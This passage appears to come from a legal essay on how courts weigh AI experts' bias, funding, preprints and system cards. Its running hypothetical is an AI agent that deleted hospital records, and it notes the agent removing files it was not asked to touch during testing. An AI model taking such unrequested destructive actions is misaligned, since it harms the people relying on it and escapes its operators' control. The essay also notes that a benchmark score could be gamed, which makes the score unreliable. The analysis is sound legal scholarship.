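The lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator under the French-Swiss border, were an extreme case of this problem. The plaintiffs feared that the collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Johnson (2009) observes in *The Black Hole Case* that every potential expert had a personal stake. Physicists might want to protect their careers, and anyone who believed the warnings might fear for their life.

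A judge could not easily have avoided relying on physicists connected with the collider. CERN, the laboratory that built it, employed about 2,500 people, and nearly 9,000 physicists around the world were officially involved in its experiments. CERN claimed that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research. The collider had also become the laboratory's main work, so abandoning it would have left CERN with little to do.

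No court reached the merits of these claims. A federal court in Hawaii, for example, dismissed one for lack of jurisdiction. Johnson nevertheless set out a way for judges to assess such cases without simply choosing which physicists to believe. The judge would examine the potential for four kinds of failure: defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias and influence. Johnson mentions artificially intelligent machines among the technologies that might lead to the next such case.

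Each has a counterpart in the running case:

- **Defective theory.** The developer assumed that an agent with limited dangerous capabilities was safe to use with patient records. B can challenge that assumption without seeing the company's files.
- **Faulty work.** The staff may have tested the wrong version of the agent, run too few trials or misread the logs. D could check this with access to the records.
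- **Credulity and neglect.** The staff may have trusted the tests because earlier releases had gone well, and never looked for unrequested deletions. Internal messages would be useful evidence on this point.
- **Bias and influence.** The people who ran the tests may have had no power to delay the release, or may have expected a bonus if it happened on time. The court would need to know who made the decision and what they stood to gain.

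The first two inquiries are the most valuable because they can reveal a mistake no matter who made it. An employee with a large shareholding may have run an excellent test that an honest critic with no money at stake misunderstood. The fourth inquiry can show a motive for error, which helps a judge decide how hard to look for errors but doesn't prove that there are any.

Evidence is easier to obtain in the AI case than in Johnson's example, where nobody could have examined the most relevant evidence because it would have been inside a black hole. A court can order an AI developer to hand over its logs. The hospital group's experts could then examine much of the evidence on which A relies, provided that the developer kept complete records and the group can afford to have someone read them.

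### Former employees and outside reviewers

Someone who has left the company may know almost as much as A without depending on her former employer for a salary. But she may still own shares, hope to return, or bear a grudge. Her knowledge also goes out of date quickly. If she left six months before the release, she may never have seen the version of the agent that the hospital used.

She may also have signed a confidentiality agreement. A court can normally still order her to give evidence, and the judge can restrict who sees trade secrets. But the agreement may discourage her from talking to the hospital group's lawyers beforehand. If they don't know that the company cancelled a longer test, they may not ask her about it.

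Testimony under oath from a former insider helps because the witness can explain and defend her own statements. In *Musk v. Altman*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed testimony from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, about an article on AI regulation that she had written with a colleague. It did not allow Musk's side to introduce the contents of a newspaper report by having another former board member confirm quotations from it. That witness could not have explained or defended the journalist's statements.

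Outside reviewers could supply some of the knowledge that critics lack. The British government's AI Security Institute, for example, has run sabotage tests on Anthropic's models. The embedded auditors that Bengio and his co-authors want would see even more, including abandoned tests and warnings that managers overruled. Their notes would be especially valuable because they would have written them before anyone knew there would be a lawsuit. The other tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* impressed Learned Hand for much the same reason.

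A court that is told such a reviewer is "independent" still needs to know which systems and records she could examine, who decided what she should investigate, and whether the company could stop her from publishing or end her access. California's new law on AI auditors covers some of this by requiring audit reports to disclose important gaps in access or evidence.

A company may want to describe a review to the jury without calling the reviewer. OpenAI faced limits on doing this in *Musk v. Altman*. The law firm WilmerHale had investigated Altman's dismissal as chief executive, and Musk asked the judge to exclude evidence of its findings. He argued that they were hearsay and unfairly prejudicial, and that OpenAI had been selective about which privileged material it disclosed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers,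 but not that it had relied on an independent investigation by a prominent law firm.

The judge objected to OpenAI using the scope or nature of the investigation to strengthen its position, because the parties would then have needed a separate "mini-trial" about it. She did not find that the investigation was biased. The ruling had nothing to do with AI safety methods, but a similar problem would arise if the developer hired a consultancy after the hospital incident and A told the jury that an independent review had approved the tests. A judge who followed the same reasoning would probably exclude that remark. The developer would do better to call the consultant as a witness, disclose what she had seen and let the hospital group question her.

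### What A can prove

A should be allowed to testify in England, Canada and the American federal courts, assuming that A's evidence meets the ordinary requirements for expert testimony. Under *White Burgess*, A's job would probably not be a serious obstacle, but the shares could be, depending on how much A stands to lose. If losing the case would reduce their value by a week's pay, they add little to the interest A already has as an employee. If it would cost A half a lifetime's savings, a Canadian judge might seriously consider excluding A's opinions. A's position would be worse still if A had approved the release and could face personal liability for it.

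Even then, the developer could ask A to describe events as an ordinary witness, but it would need another expert to say whether the tests were good enough.

| Subject of A's evidence | Why A is useful | What the court should check |
|---|---|---|
| What the staff tested and what they found | A may have been present and can explain the records | Whether the original logs agree with A's account |
| Whether the staff ran the tests competently | A knows why they chose particular tasks and settings | Whether A is judging A's own work, and whether D can reproduce the results |
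| Whether competent practitioners accept the tests | A can describe practice inside the company and perhaps elsewhere | Whether people with less at stake agree after seeing the same evidence |

A's evidence is weakest on the last subject. The developer may try to support it with evidence from safety researchers at rival companies. They could form a responsible body under *Bolam*, because they are competent practitioners and the legal test does not require them to be disinterested. But if their companies use the same tests as the developer, they are less independent than their separate employers make them look, because a judgment against the developer would imply that their own employers had been careless too.

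A judge could ask what those researchers did before the lawsuit. If a rival relied on similar tests before giving its own agent access to its payroll or source code, it evidently trusted the tests to protect systems it depended on. That is better evidence than its researcher's praise in court. But if the rival also required a person to approve every deletion, its conduct does not support releasing an agent without that precaution.

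A's own earlier writing could matter even more. Suppose A sent a message a week before the release asking for another month to test what the agent did without instructions, and managers refused. The hospital group could use that message to challenge A's testimony that the tests were adequate. If A had instead recorded detailed reasons for thinking a longer test unnecessary, the developer could show that A held that opinion before the lawsuit, though the court would still have to decide whether the reasons were good.

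## Funding and fees as grounds for doubting an expert

B's income matters as well as A's. B, the university professor, does research funded by a philanthropy that fears an AI catastrophe, and the hospital group will also pay B to prepare for trial and testify. The developer's lawyers will want the jury to know about both payments.

### How lawyers prove bias

Lawyers call an attack on a witness's credibility "impeachment", and showing bias is a common way to do it. In the leading American case, *United States v. Abel* (1984), John Abel was tried for bank robbery, and his accomplice, Kurt Ehle, testified against him. A friend of both men, Robert Mills, told the jury that Ehle had admitted planning to implicate Abel falsely. The prosecutor then recalled Ehle, who said that all three belonged to a secret prison gang whose members had to lie for one another. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the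 jury could hear this as evidence of Mills's bias.

In *Abel*, the court defined bias as a relationship between a party and a witness that might lead the witness to slant her testimony, "unconsciously or otherwise". Liking, dislike, fear and self-interest can all produce it. Proof of bias is "almost always relevant" because the jury has to decide whom to believe. If a witness denies being biased, the lawyer may bring other evidence to contradict her. *§ 22.04 Bias Impeachment*, part of a treatise on evidence, notes that several states have written rules on bias but the Federal Rules have none, so federal judges rely on *Abel*.

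A shared membership can show bias even without proof that the witness accepts everything the group believes, but the type of group matters. The court in *Abel* remarked that a jury would probably not infer bias if Abel and Mills had both belonged to the Book of the Month Club. Suppose B attends conferences on effective altruism. Many members of that movement have opinions about AI companies, which makes it more relevant than a book club, though it does not require its members to lie. The judge could let the developer ask about it and still forbid loaded words, as the judge in *Abel* did when he banned the gang's name, "Aryan Brotherhood", from the trial.

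Questions about money are routine. In federal civil cases, a hired expert must normally disclose her pay, her publications from the previous ten years and the cases in which she testified during the previous four years. If she has testified thirty times, always against technology companies, the jury will probably hear about it.

### Russell's fee in Musk v. Altman

According to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026), Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour. Slashdot's *OpenAI President Discloses His Stake In the Company Is Worth $30 Billion* quotes a Business Insider report that this rate covered 40 hours of preparation and that experts in prominent cases usually charge $500 to $1,000 an hour. But The Verge's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks* put his rate at $4,000 an hour.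 The CSR Journal's *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour, Highlights AI Risks*, a weaker source, reports that he charged $1,500 an hour after the first 40 hours and expected to earn about $235,000 in total, a fifth of his income for the year.

Courts seldom exclude an expert for charging an ordinary fee, though lawyers can cross-examine the expert about it. Preparing evidence takes time, and if only volunteers could testify, courts would hear mostly from people with strong feelings about the case. It is more dangerous for an expert's pay to depend on the result, and lawyers' ethics rules in most American states forbid this, as does English guidance for experts.

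Russell's fee is also hard to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court after its CEO co-signed* reports that OpenAI, in its motion to exclude him, called him a "prominent AI doomer" who had made a career of warning that AI might kill everyone. If so, he held the opinion long before Musk paid him, which undermines the idea that Musk bought it. In 2023 he and Sam Altman signed a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Musk's lawyers presumably chose Russell because they knew what he thought. The money could still have affected his emphasis, or made him less willing to concede a point.

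Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and one of the defendants, testified that his stake in the company was worth nearly $30 billion, more than 100,000 times Russell's reported total. Brockman was describing events he had taken part in, so a more neutral witness could not have replaced him, but the jury could consider what he stood to lose.

### Research done for a lawsuit

The timing of an expert's research can matter more than her fee. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court returned a case about a morning-sickness drug to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The families' experts had reanalysed other people's studies, relied on animal tests and compared the drug's chemical structure with those of suspect drugs. Every published study had found that the drug did not cause birth defects.

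In the second opinion, reprinted as Environmental Law Reporter's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995), Judge Kozinski said that taking money to testify does not necessarily make an expert unreliable. He thought it very significant, though, whether her opinion grew out of research she had done independently of the lawsuit. He gave three reasons:

- Findings that she recorded before anyone hired her limit how far she can adjust her opinion to suit a client.
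- Independent research usually has to meet certain standards to attract funding and institutional support.
- Few scientists are already working on any given question, so a party can't shop around endlessly for the answer it wants.

None of the families' experts had studied the drug's effect on limbs before lawyers hired them, and none had published their work on it in a scientific journal. An expert in that position needs other objective evidence that her method is sound. Kozinski wanted proof that the experts had followed scientific method as practised by at least "a recognized minority" of scientists in their field. This is close to *Bolam*'s tolerance for minority opinion, but it applies to how an expert reached her conclusion.

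B would do well under this test if B had published work on unprompted behaviour in AI agents before the hospital lost its records. D, the independent evaluator, would have more difficulty, because D can test this agent only after the lawsuit begins. D could make up for that by writing down the test procedure in advance, using methods that other evaluators already use, and giving the developer every result, including failed runs.

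Kozinski's second reason is weaker for AI safety than for most sciences. A grant from a public agency with expert reviewers suggests that other scientists respect a proposal, but one from a donor who already believes in a danger may show mainly that the proposal fits the donor's beliefs.

Research can also be suspect when a likely defendant pays for it. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), which followed the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the Supreme Court noted studies on how unpredictably juries award punitive damages. It declined to rely on them because Exxon had paid for some of the research, but it did not say that the studies were wrong.

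### Money from AI companies

In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling superhuman AI. Two months earlier, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had started a separate fund of more than $10 million with help from several philanthropies. Companies also give researchers free credits to use their models. A $1,000 credit is a small sum, but a researcher needs access to a model to test it and may worry about losing that access.

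Jobs are probably a stronger ground for doubting an expert than grants are. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A young academic who criticises a company's tests may therefore be criticising a future employer. Many former employees of AI companies still hold shares in them.

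The best-known criticism of this system, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), compares large technology companies with tobacco companies. In the 1950s, cigarette makers facing evidence that linked smoking to cancer set up their own research body and paid academics whose work helped create doubt about the link. The Abdallas argue that technology companies also fund research to look responsible, to influence universities and the questions their scientists ask, and to find sympathetic academics. They looked at AI professors at four leading universities and found that, of those whose funding they could trace, more than half had taken money from large technology companies.

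The comparison with tobacco has limits. Cigarettes have little use beyond pleasure, and the tobacco companies hid what they knew about a danger that other scientists could already measure. AI has many legitimate uses, and much company-funded research is ordinary computer science that takes no position on safety. The share of professors who received money also does not show how many changed their conclusions. The Abdallas' best point for a court is that funding can affect which questions researchers study, so a field can produce honest answers for years without anyone receiving a grant to study the most awkward question.

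OpenAI's foundation is hard to classify as either industry or charity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports grants to 208 groups, for purposes such as AI literacy and veterans' mental health, when the foundation held about $130 billion of equity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* says that the foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company. A witness whose charity receives money from the foundation should expect the same questions as one whom the company pays directly.

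### Money from philanthropists

The largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic AI risk is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. A court can't treat philanthropy and industry as opposites. According to Coefficient Giving's published grant records, in 2017 it gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years and received a seat on the board. It also gave Russell's research centre at Berkeley about $5.6 million in 2016 and about $11.4 million in 2021.

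The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended roughly $34 million in grants in 2025, mostly for work on AI. Much of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, in which Dustin Moskovitz took part. In 2022, before it collapsed because of fraud, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was a major source of safety grants through its charitable arm and a large shareholder in Anthropic.

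A donor's investment in a developer is a financial interest, even if the donor wants to influence how the developer behaves or plans to give the profits away. If B's funder held shares in Anthropic and the hospital had bought its agent from a competitor, the competitor's lawyers could reasonably ask B about those shares. Such connections may become more common, because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, as Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). A professor who never deals with Anthropic could therefore come to depend on its share price for funding.

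Ethics scholars also have funders with opinions. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and Open Society Foundations. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on making AI serve people and communities. These foundations generally want corporate power to be less concentrated. If C, the AI ethics scholar, has a grant from one of them, the developer can put the same questions to C as to B.

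### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to try to find out who was paying some of its critics. It served them as part of its lawsuit with Musk. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August OpenAI served one on Encode, an AI safety nonprofit, and another on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that on 19 August a man brought legal papers to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the watchdog The Midas Project.

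In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) is hostile to OpenAI but reproduces both sides' statements and the nine requests to Encode. One request was for information about any money from Musk. Another was for all of Encode's funding sources, with the amount and date of each contribution. Encode supported SB 53, a California bill on transparency at large AI companies, and a third request was for all documents about the bill.

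Calvin said that Musk had not funded Encode and had nothing to do with the bill, and that OpenAI was using an unrelated lawsuit to intimidate people who wanted to regulate it. He thought a question about funding from Musk might have been fair, but he objected to handing over private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Johnston said that if OpenAI had merely asked whether Musk paid him, he would have told it that Musk did not.

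The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He described the broad wording as standard language that lawyers negotiate down. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had submitted only "comments for harmonization with other standards".

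Kwon had a point about groups that join a lawsuit, since a judge may want to know whether a supposedly independent supporter is working for one side. But it is much harder to see why OpenAI needed every document about a state bill to find that out. The courts did not settle the matter. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge blocked further inquiry into Musk's bid for OpenAI and Meta's possible role in it, but that was a different dispute. Kwon later said the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions to Encode unanswered.

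American constitutional law gives some protection to lists of supporters. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing a civil rights organisation to name its members, who had faced reprisals when identified. An expert witness has a weaker claim to that protection than a campaigner because she has agreed to give evidence that the jury must assess. The developer in the running case should be able to learn the amount and terms of B's grants and see any messages from the funder about the lawsuit. The developer would need a much better reason to demand the names of everyone else the funder supports.

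### What sponsorship does to results in medicine

Medical researchers have studied the effect of funding for decades. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most clinical trial reports declare who paid, and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to compare. A 2017 review for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials.

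In their 2017 review, Lundh and colleagues found that trials sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely than others to report that a treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50 out of 100 independent trials reported that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes an earlier version of the review, based on 48 papers, which also found that sponsored studies were less likely to detect harms. The 2017 figures on harms were too imprecise to show a clear difference.

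More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also found that results favoured the sponsor more often when industry alone had funded the trial (92%) than when funding was mixed (80%). Part of the difference may not be due to bias, because a company has good reason to pay for large trials only of drugs that already look promising.

In the Cochrane review, sponsored trials did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and somewhat better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment). Badly run trials therefore do not seem to explain the result. The reviewers suspected less visible choices, such as comparing a new drug with a poor dose of an old one or leaving out unwelcome results. A developer could make a similar choice by testing its agent only on tasks it expected the agent to handle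 safely.

Nobody appears to have produced a comparable review for AI safety. The tests vary too much, models change between them, and many papers say little about free credits or the authors' shareholdings. Researchers could start with models that both their developers and outsiders had tested, and compare how often each group reported a serious fault. They would need to do the same for evaluators funded by people worried about catastrophe, because those evaluators might be too ready to find serious faults. Until then, a lawyer can cite the medical figures to show that funding deserves attention, but not to show how much it distorts AI research or in which direction.

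### What B's grant proves about B and the field

The developer could mean three different things when it attacks B's funding, and each needs different evidence.

The accusation could mean that the money changed B's opinion. The jury would want to know what B wrote before the first grant. If B was already arguing that capability tests are weak evidence of what an agent will do unprompted, the grant did not create that opinion. If B had praised such tests until the grant arrived, the accusation would be more plausible, although new incidents might have changed B's mind. The terms of the grant also matter, especially whether the funder could see results early or stop B from publishing them.

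The funder may have chosen B because B already held this opinion. That would not make B insincere or mistaken, but it could give the court a false picture of the field. Imagine 100 qualified researchers, half of whom think the usual tests are adequate and half of whom do not. A donor funds 30 of the critics, who can now write four papers a year each, while everyone else writes one. The critics produce 140 papers and the other researchers 50. About 74% of the papers are critical, even though the field is evenly divided and the funding changed nobody's mind. The developer could fairly object if B cited the number of critical papers as proof of a consensus.

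Finally, it could mean that B and other critics with the same funder should count as fewer experts than they are. Goldman makes this point about experts who do not reach their views independently. A shared funder is a reason to look for such dependence, but people can take money from the same source and disagree. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest on AI risk and gave prizes to some entries that argued against common reasons for expecting catastrophe. The developer would have a better argument if ten grantees had all relied on one experiment, or if the funder had stopped funding people who reached other conclusions.

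The same questions apply to A, the developer's researcher. Did A think these tests adequate before joining the company? Does the company mostly hire people who believe that it can release AI safely? If five of A's colleagues agree with A, did they all rely on the same internal report? A court is inconsistent if it assumes that B's donor bought B's opinion but treats A's salary as irrelevant because A is an engineer.

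Applying the same rule to A and B need not lead to the same result. A's shares may lose value if the developer loses, while B's grant will probably continue whoever wins. A has the more direct interest in the verdict here, so the jury may reasonably be more sceptical of A. The comparison could change if B's next grant depended on helping to defeat AI companies in court, or if A's shares were worth very little.

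Funding matters most when the jury has to take an expert's word for something. If B says that experienced researchers distrust the developer's tests, the jury can't easily check this, so it should know who pays B and those researchers. Funding matters less if B points to an entry in the developer's log showing that the agent deleted files during testing, because anyone can look at the log.

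## Preprints, forum posts and company reports as evidence

The test logs would be the best evidence of what the agent did, but each side will also want to use other documents. The developer published a system card with the agent. D, the independent evaluator, has written preprints and forum posts about testing agents, and the other witnesses will probably cite similar work. Whether a court may consider such a document depends more on what a party wants to prove with it than on where it appeared.

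### Where AI safety research appears

AI researchers publish quickly because their subject changes quickly. A journal may take a year to review a paper, and by then the developer may have withdrawn the model that the paper describes.

| Outlet | Who checks the work before it appears | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, an online archive of preprints | Moderators check that a paper is on topic and looks like research, but do not review its results | Authors can post corrected versions, and the old ones stay online |
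| Conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | Usually three or more reviewers, who read the paper but seldom repeat the experiments | Some conferences publish the reviews |
| The Alignment Forum | The site limits posting to approved members | Members comment, and authors can revise |
| LessWrong, a related forum | Moderators screen new users, but members of the public can join and post | Readers comment and vote |
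| Company research pages | The company's own staff | Companies sometimes release code or data |
| System cards | The company's own staff, sometimes with outside testers | Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests in full |

The same work may appear in several of these places. A conference may accept a paper months after the preprint came out. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has also generally required review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere before it will post them. A lawyer should therefore check a paper's history before dismissing it as "only a preprint".

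### Four uses of a document

US Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* define hearsay as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. Federal courts exclude hearsay unless a rule or statute allows it, mainly because a lawyer can't cross-examine a document. But the hearsay rule does not apply to every reason a party may have for offering a document.

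If the party wants to prove that the document is true, the easiest way is to show that the opposing party wrote it. The hospital group may use the developer's statements against it, including anything an employee said about her work while she worked there. The developer can't use this rule to show the jury its own favourable statements.

Published research can be admitted under a narrower rule, the learned-treatise exception in Rule 803(18). It covers a statement in a treatise, periodical or pamphlet if an expert witness relies on it or a lawyer puts it to the expert in cross-examination. That expert, another expert or the judge must also recognise the publication as a reliable authority. The lawyer may then read the statement aloud, but the jury does not receive a copy. *§ 33.16 Learned Treatises*, part of a textbook on evidence, explains that these limits keep a knowledgeable person available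 to interpret the text and stop jurors from misusing it in the jury room.

Rule 803(18) does not mention websites, but a report for the Federal Judicial Center notes that courts have admitted videotapes under it. An expert who wants to use a preprint may therefore find it harder to prove that it is authoritative than to defend its format. State law varies. Michigan lets lawyers use treatises only to attack a witness's credibility, and Pennsylvania, where *Jones v. Chidester* made juries decide whether a school of thought exists, has not adopted the learned-treatise exception.

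A document can also show what the developer knew, even if nobody proves that it is true. Suppose a customer emailed the developer before the release to say that a trial version of the agent had deleted files. The email would show that the developer had received a warning, but the hospital group would need other evidence that the agent had the fault.

Proving what researchers accepted is more complicated, because the rules depend on whether a judge or a jury decides the question. When a judge decides whether a method is accepted widely enough for an expert to testify about it, the federal rules of evidence do not bind her, except those on privilege, so she can read preprints and forum posts herself. When a jury decides whether a body of opinion exists, the ordinary rules apply, so a party will usually need an expert to describe the literature.

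Finally, under Rule 703, an expert may base her opinion on an inadmissible document if experts in her field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. The side that calls her may show the document to the jury only if its value in helping them assess her opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. She must also analyse the material herself, which Stuart Russell had not done with the extinction probabilities he cited.

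### The posts and articles in Musk v. Altman

In *Musk v. Altman*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on three pieces of writing. One was a series of social media posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. Musk wanted to use the posts to answer the argument that he had sued too late, by showing that he had had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn earlier. He said he was not offering them as proof that their contents were true.

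The judge excluded the posts. Musk had already said that he reached that conclusion and hired lawyers in 2023, so posts from 2024 could not help him. A party can't avoid the hearsay rule just by naming another purpose for a document, because the document must also be relevant to that purpose.

Musk would also have struggled to present the posts as OpenAI's own statements if the executive had written them after leaving the company. If a safety researcher resigns from the developer and criticises its tests online the next day, the hospital group should plan to call her as a witness.

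The other two pieces were the newspaper report and the article Helen Toner wrote with a colleague. No witness had written the report, so the judge excluded testimony that quoted it. She allowed Toner and her colleague to answer questions about their article, and told the parties to take the same approach to other disputes.

### A system card in all four uses

Suppose the developer reports in its system card that the agent scored below the company's threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities, and that during safety training the agent occasionally removed files nobody had asked it to touch.

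The hospital group can use the statement about removed files as proof that the files were removed, because the developer made the statement. The developer may then ask the judge to admit any other part of the card that the jury ought in fairness to consider alongside it. Otherwise, the developer can't rely on the card to prove that the agent scored below the threshold. It would have to call a witness such as A, its researcher, or produce the test logs. The logs may qualify as business records if staff routinely made them at the time of the tests and nothing suggests they are untrustworthy.

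The same statement would show that someone at the company knew about the deletions, if the company wrote it before the release. Developers sometimes revise their cards, so the hospital group needs the original version.

The card is much weaker evidence of what researchers accept, because it describes one company's practice. If ten rival companies' cards all described propensity evaluations, that would suggest a custom, but the cards would be hearsay in a case against this developer. D could rely on them to support an opinion about industry practice. A party could also try Rule 807, which admits trustworthy hearsay when it is better evidence than anything else the party could reasonably obtain. That would be difficult if the party could call an engineer from one of those companies.

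Experienced evaluators rely on system cards, which suggests that an expert can reasonably do so. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated some unusually high scores by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on publicly available tasks. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model on those tasks, and Anthropic said it had not. METR also pointed to similar strengths described in Anthropic's system card, and made simple checks for signs that the model had memorised the tasks. An expert who merely repeated the card would have less support for their opinion.

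Companies have some legal reason to be accurate. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law defines that risk in terms of mass casualties or enormous financial damage, so it probably would not cover a statement about how an office agent handles files.

### A forum post in all four uses

METR is best known for measuring "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on LessWrong, argued that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 samples. The topics of those samples were public, so a company could improve its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

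Suppose the developer in the running case used a time-horizon score to decide how long its agent could safely work alone. The post is hearsay if the hospital group offers it to prove there were only 14 samples. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw data, so D could count the samples and testify about the number.

If the developer's staff had discussed the post before the release, their messages would show that they knew of the objection, but the post's presence on a public website would not be enough to show this. If the hospital group could prove that the criticism was widely discussed, it could still argue that a careful evaluator would have come across it.

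The post is weak evidence of accepted opinion, because it shows only that at least one person distrusted the measure. One reader replied that the measurements were noisy and easy to game, but that it was hard to dispute the conclusion that horizons were growing exponentially. A post's vote count adds little evidence, because voters do not have to be experts.

D could use the post as a lead when forming an opinion. Once D has checked the data, the opinion is based on the data, and the court has little reason to care where D got the idea.

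### The English approach

Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, an English civil court may not exclude evidence merely because it is hearsay, but the judge must consider how much weight it deserves. Judges look at whether the party relying on the document could reasonably have called its author as a witness, whether she wrote it at the time of the events, whether anyone had a motive to conceal or misrepresent something, and whether she wrote it for a particular purpose. The other side can ask the court for permission to cross-examine her.

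Experts in English courts may also draw on other people's unpublished work. In *R v Abadom* (1983), a robbery case, an expert compared glass on the defendant's shoes with glass from a broken window. He used unpublished Home Office statistics to show that glass with the same optical properties was uncommon. The Court of Appeal allowed this and said that experts should identify such material so that the court can assess their conclusions.

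An English judge could therefore read both the system card and the forum post. She might discount the card's reassuring passages because the company wanted to sell the agent, and discount the post if nobody knew who wrote it. Under *Bolam*, she would still need evidence that competent practitioners accepted the developer's practice, and she could not reliably judge an author's competence from an anonymous post.

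### What peer review adds

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court said that peer review makes it more likely that someone will notice serious flaws in a method. According to Faegre Drinker's *Peer Review Can’t Save “Junk Science” from FRE 702 Judicial Gatekeeping* (2024), the court also said that publication is not essential for admissibility.

NeurIPS has twice measured how consistently its reviewers judge papers. In 2014 its organisers sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted a little over a fifth of the papers, so random decisions would have produced disagreement on about 35%. Roughly 57% of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected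 by the other.

Acceptance still carries some information despite these results. In the 2014 experiment, a paper that one committee accepted had about a 43% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with about 17% for a paper that the first committee rejected. But the experiment measured agreement between reviewers, and two committees can both accept a paper with a mistake in its code. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, later found that reviewers' scores did not predict how many citations the accepted papers received.

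Litigation over the weedkiller Roundup shows how little publication can help an expert whose work is flawed. A claimant's only expert on whether the active ingredient could cause the cancer non-Hodgkin lymphoma had published all her opinions in two peer-reviewed articles. She published one of them, which combined six studies of people exposed to the chemical, before she joined the litigation. That should have counted in her favour under Judge Kozinski's approach in the second *Daubert* opinion. Faegre Drinker reports that the court nevertheless called the paper "junk science" and found several flaws, each serious enough to exclude it.

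In *Richardson v. NBA*, a dispute over working for the basketball league without a Covid-19 vaccination, the claimant's expert relied on a preprint. *Epidemiology Expert's Testimony Consisted of Unreliable Recitations of Scientific Studies*, published by Expert Witness Profiler, reports the NBA's objection that he had rejected nearly all the studies available during the 2021–22 season in favour of one preprint from 2024. The article's title suggests the problem was how he used the research, so the case is weak authority for excluding all preprints.

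The preprint's date also limits what it could prove. A 2024 study might show how well the vaccines had worked, but not what the NBA could have known two years earlier. Similarly, a preprint that appeared after the hospital incident might help D explain why the agent failed, but could not show that the developer had ignored published warnings.

Courts do not always require expert opinions to have published support. In *Danhoff v. Fahim* (2024), Michigan's Supreme Court held that the lower courts had focused too strictly on whether a medical expert could cite published literature. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida accepted Alan Moore's opinion on Autopilot suspensions despite his informal, unrecorded conversations with Tesla owners.

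Judge Bloom held that the lack of a formal or peer-reviewed study did not necessarily make Moore's source or inference unreliable. Engineers may rely on knowledge and experience without running experiments, and the conversations showed that Moore had direct knowledge of how drivers reacted to suspensions. The conversations were not enough to support his unexplained opinion on driver training, although the victims' lawyers said he had spoken to more than 50 customers who had received no training.

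### Corrections after publication

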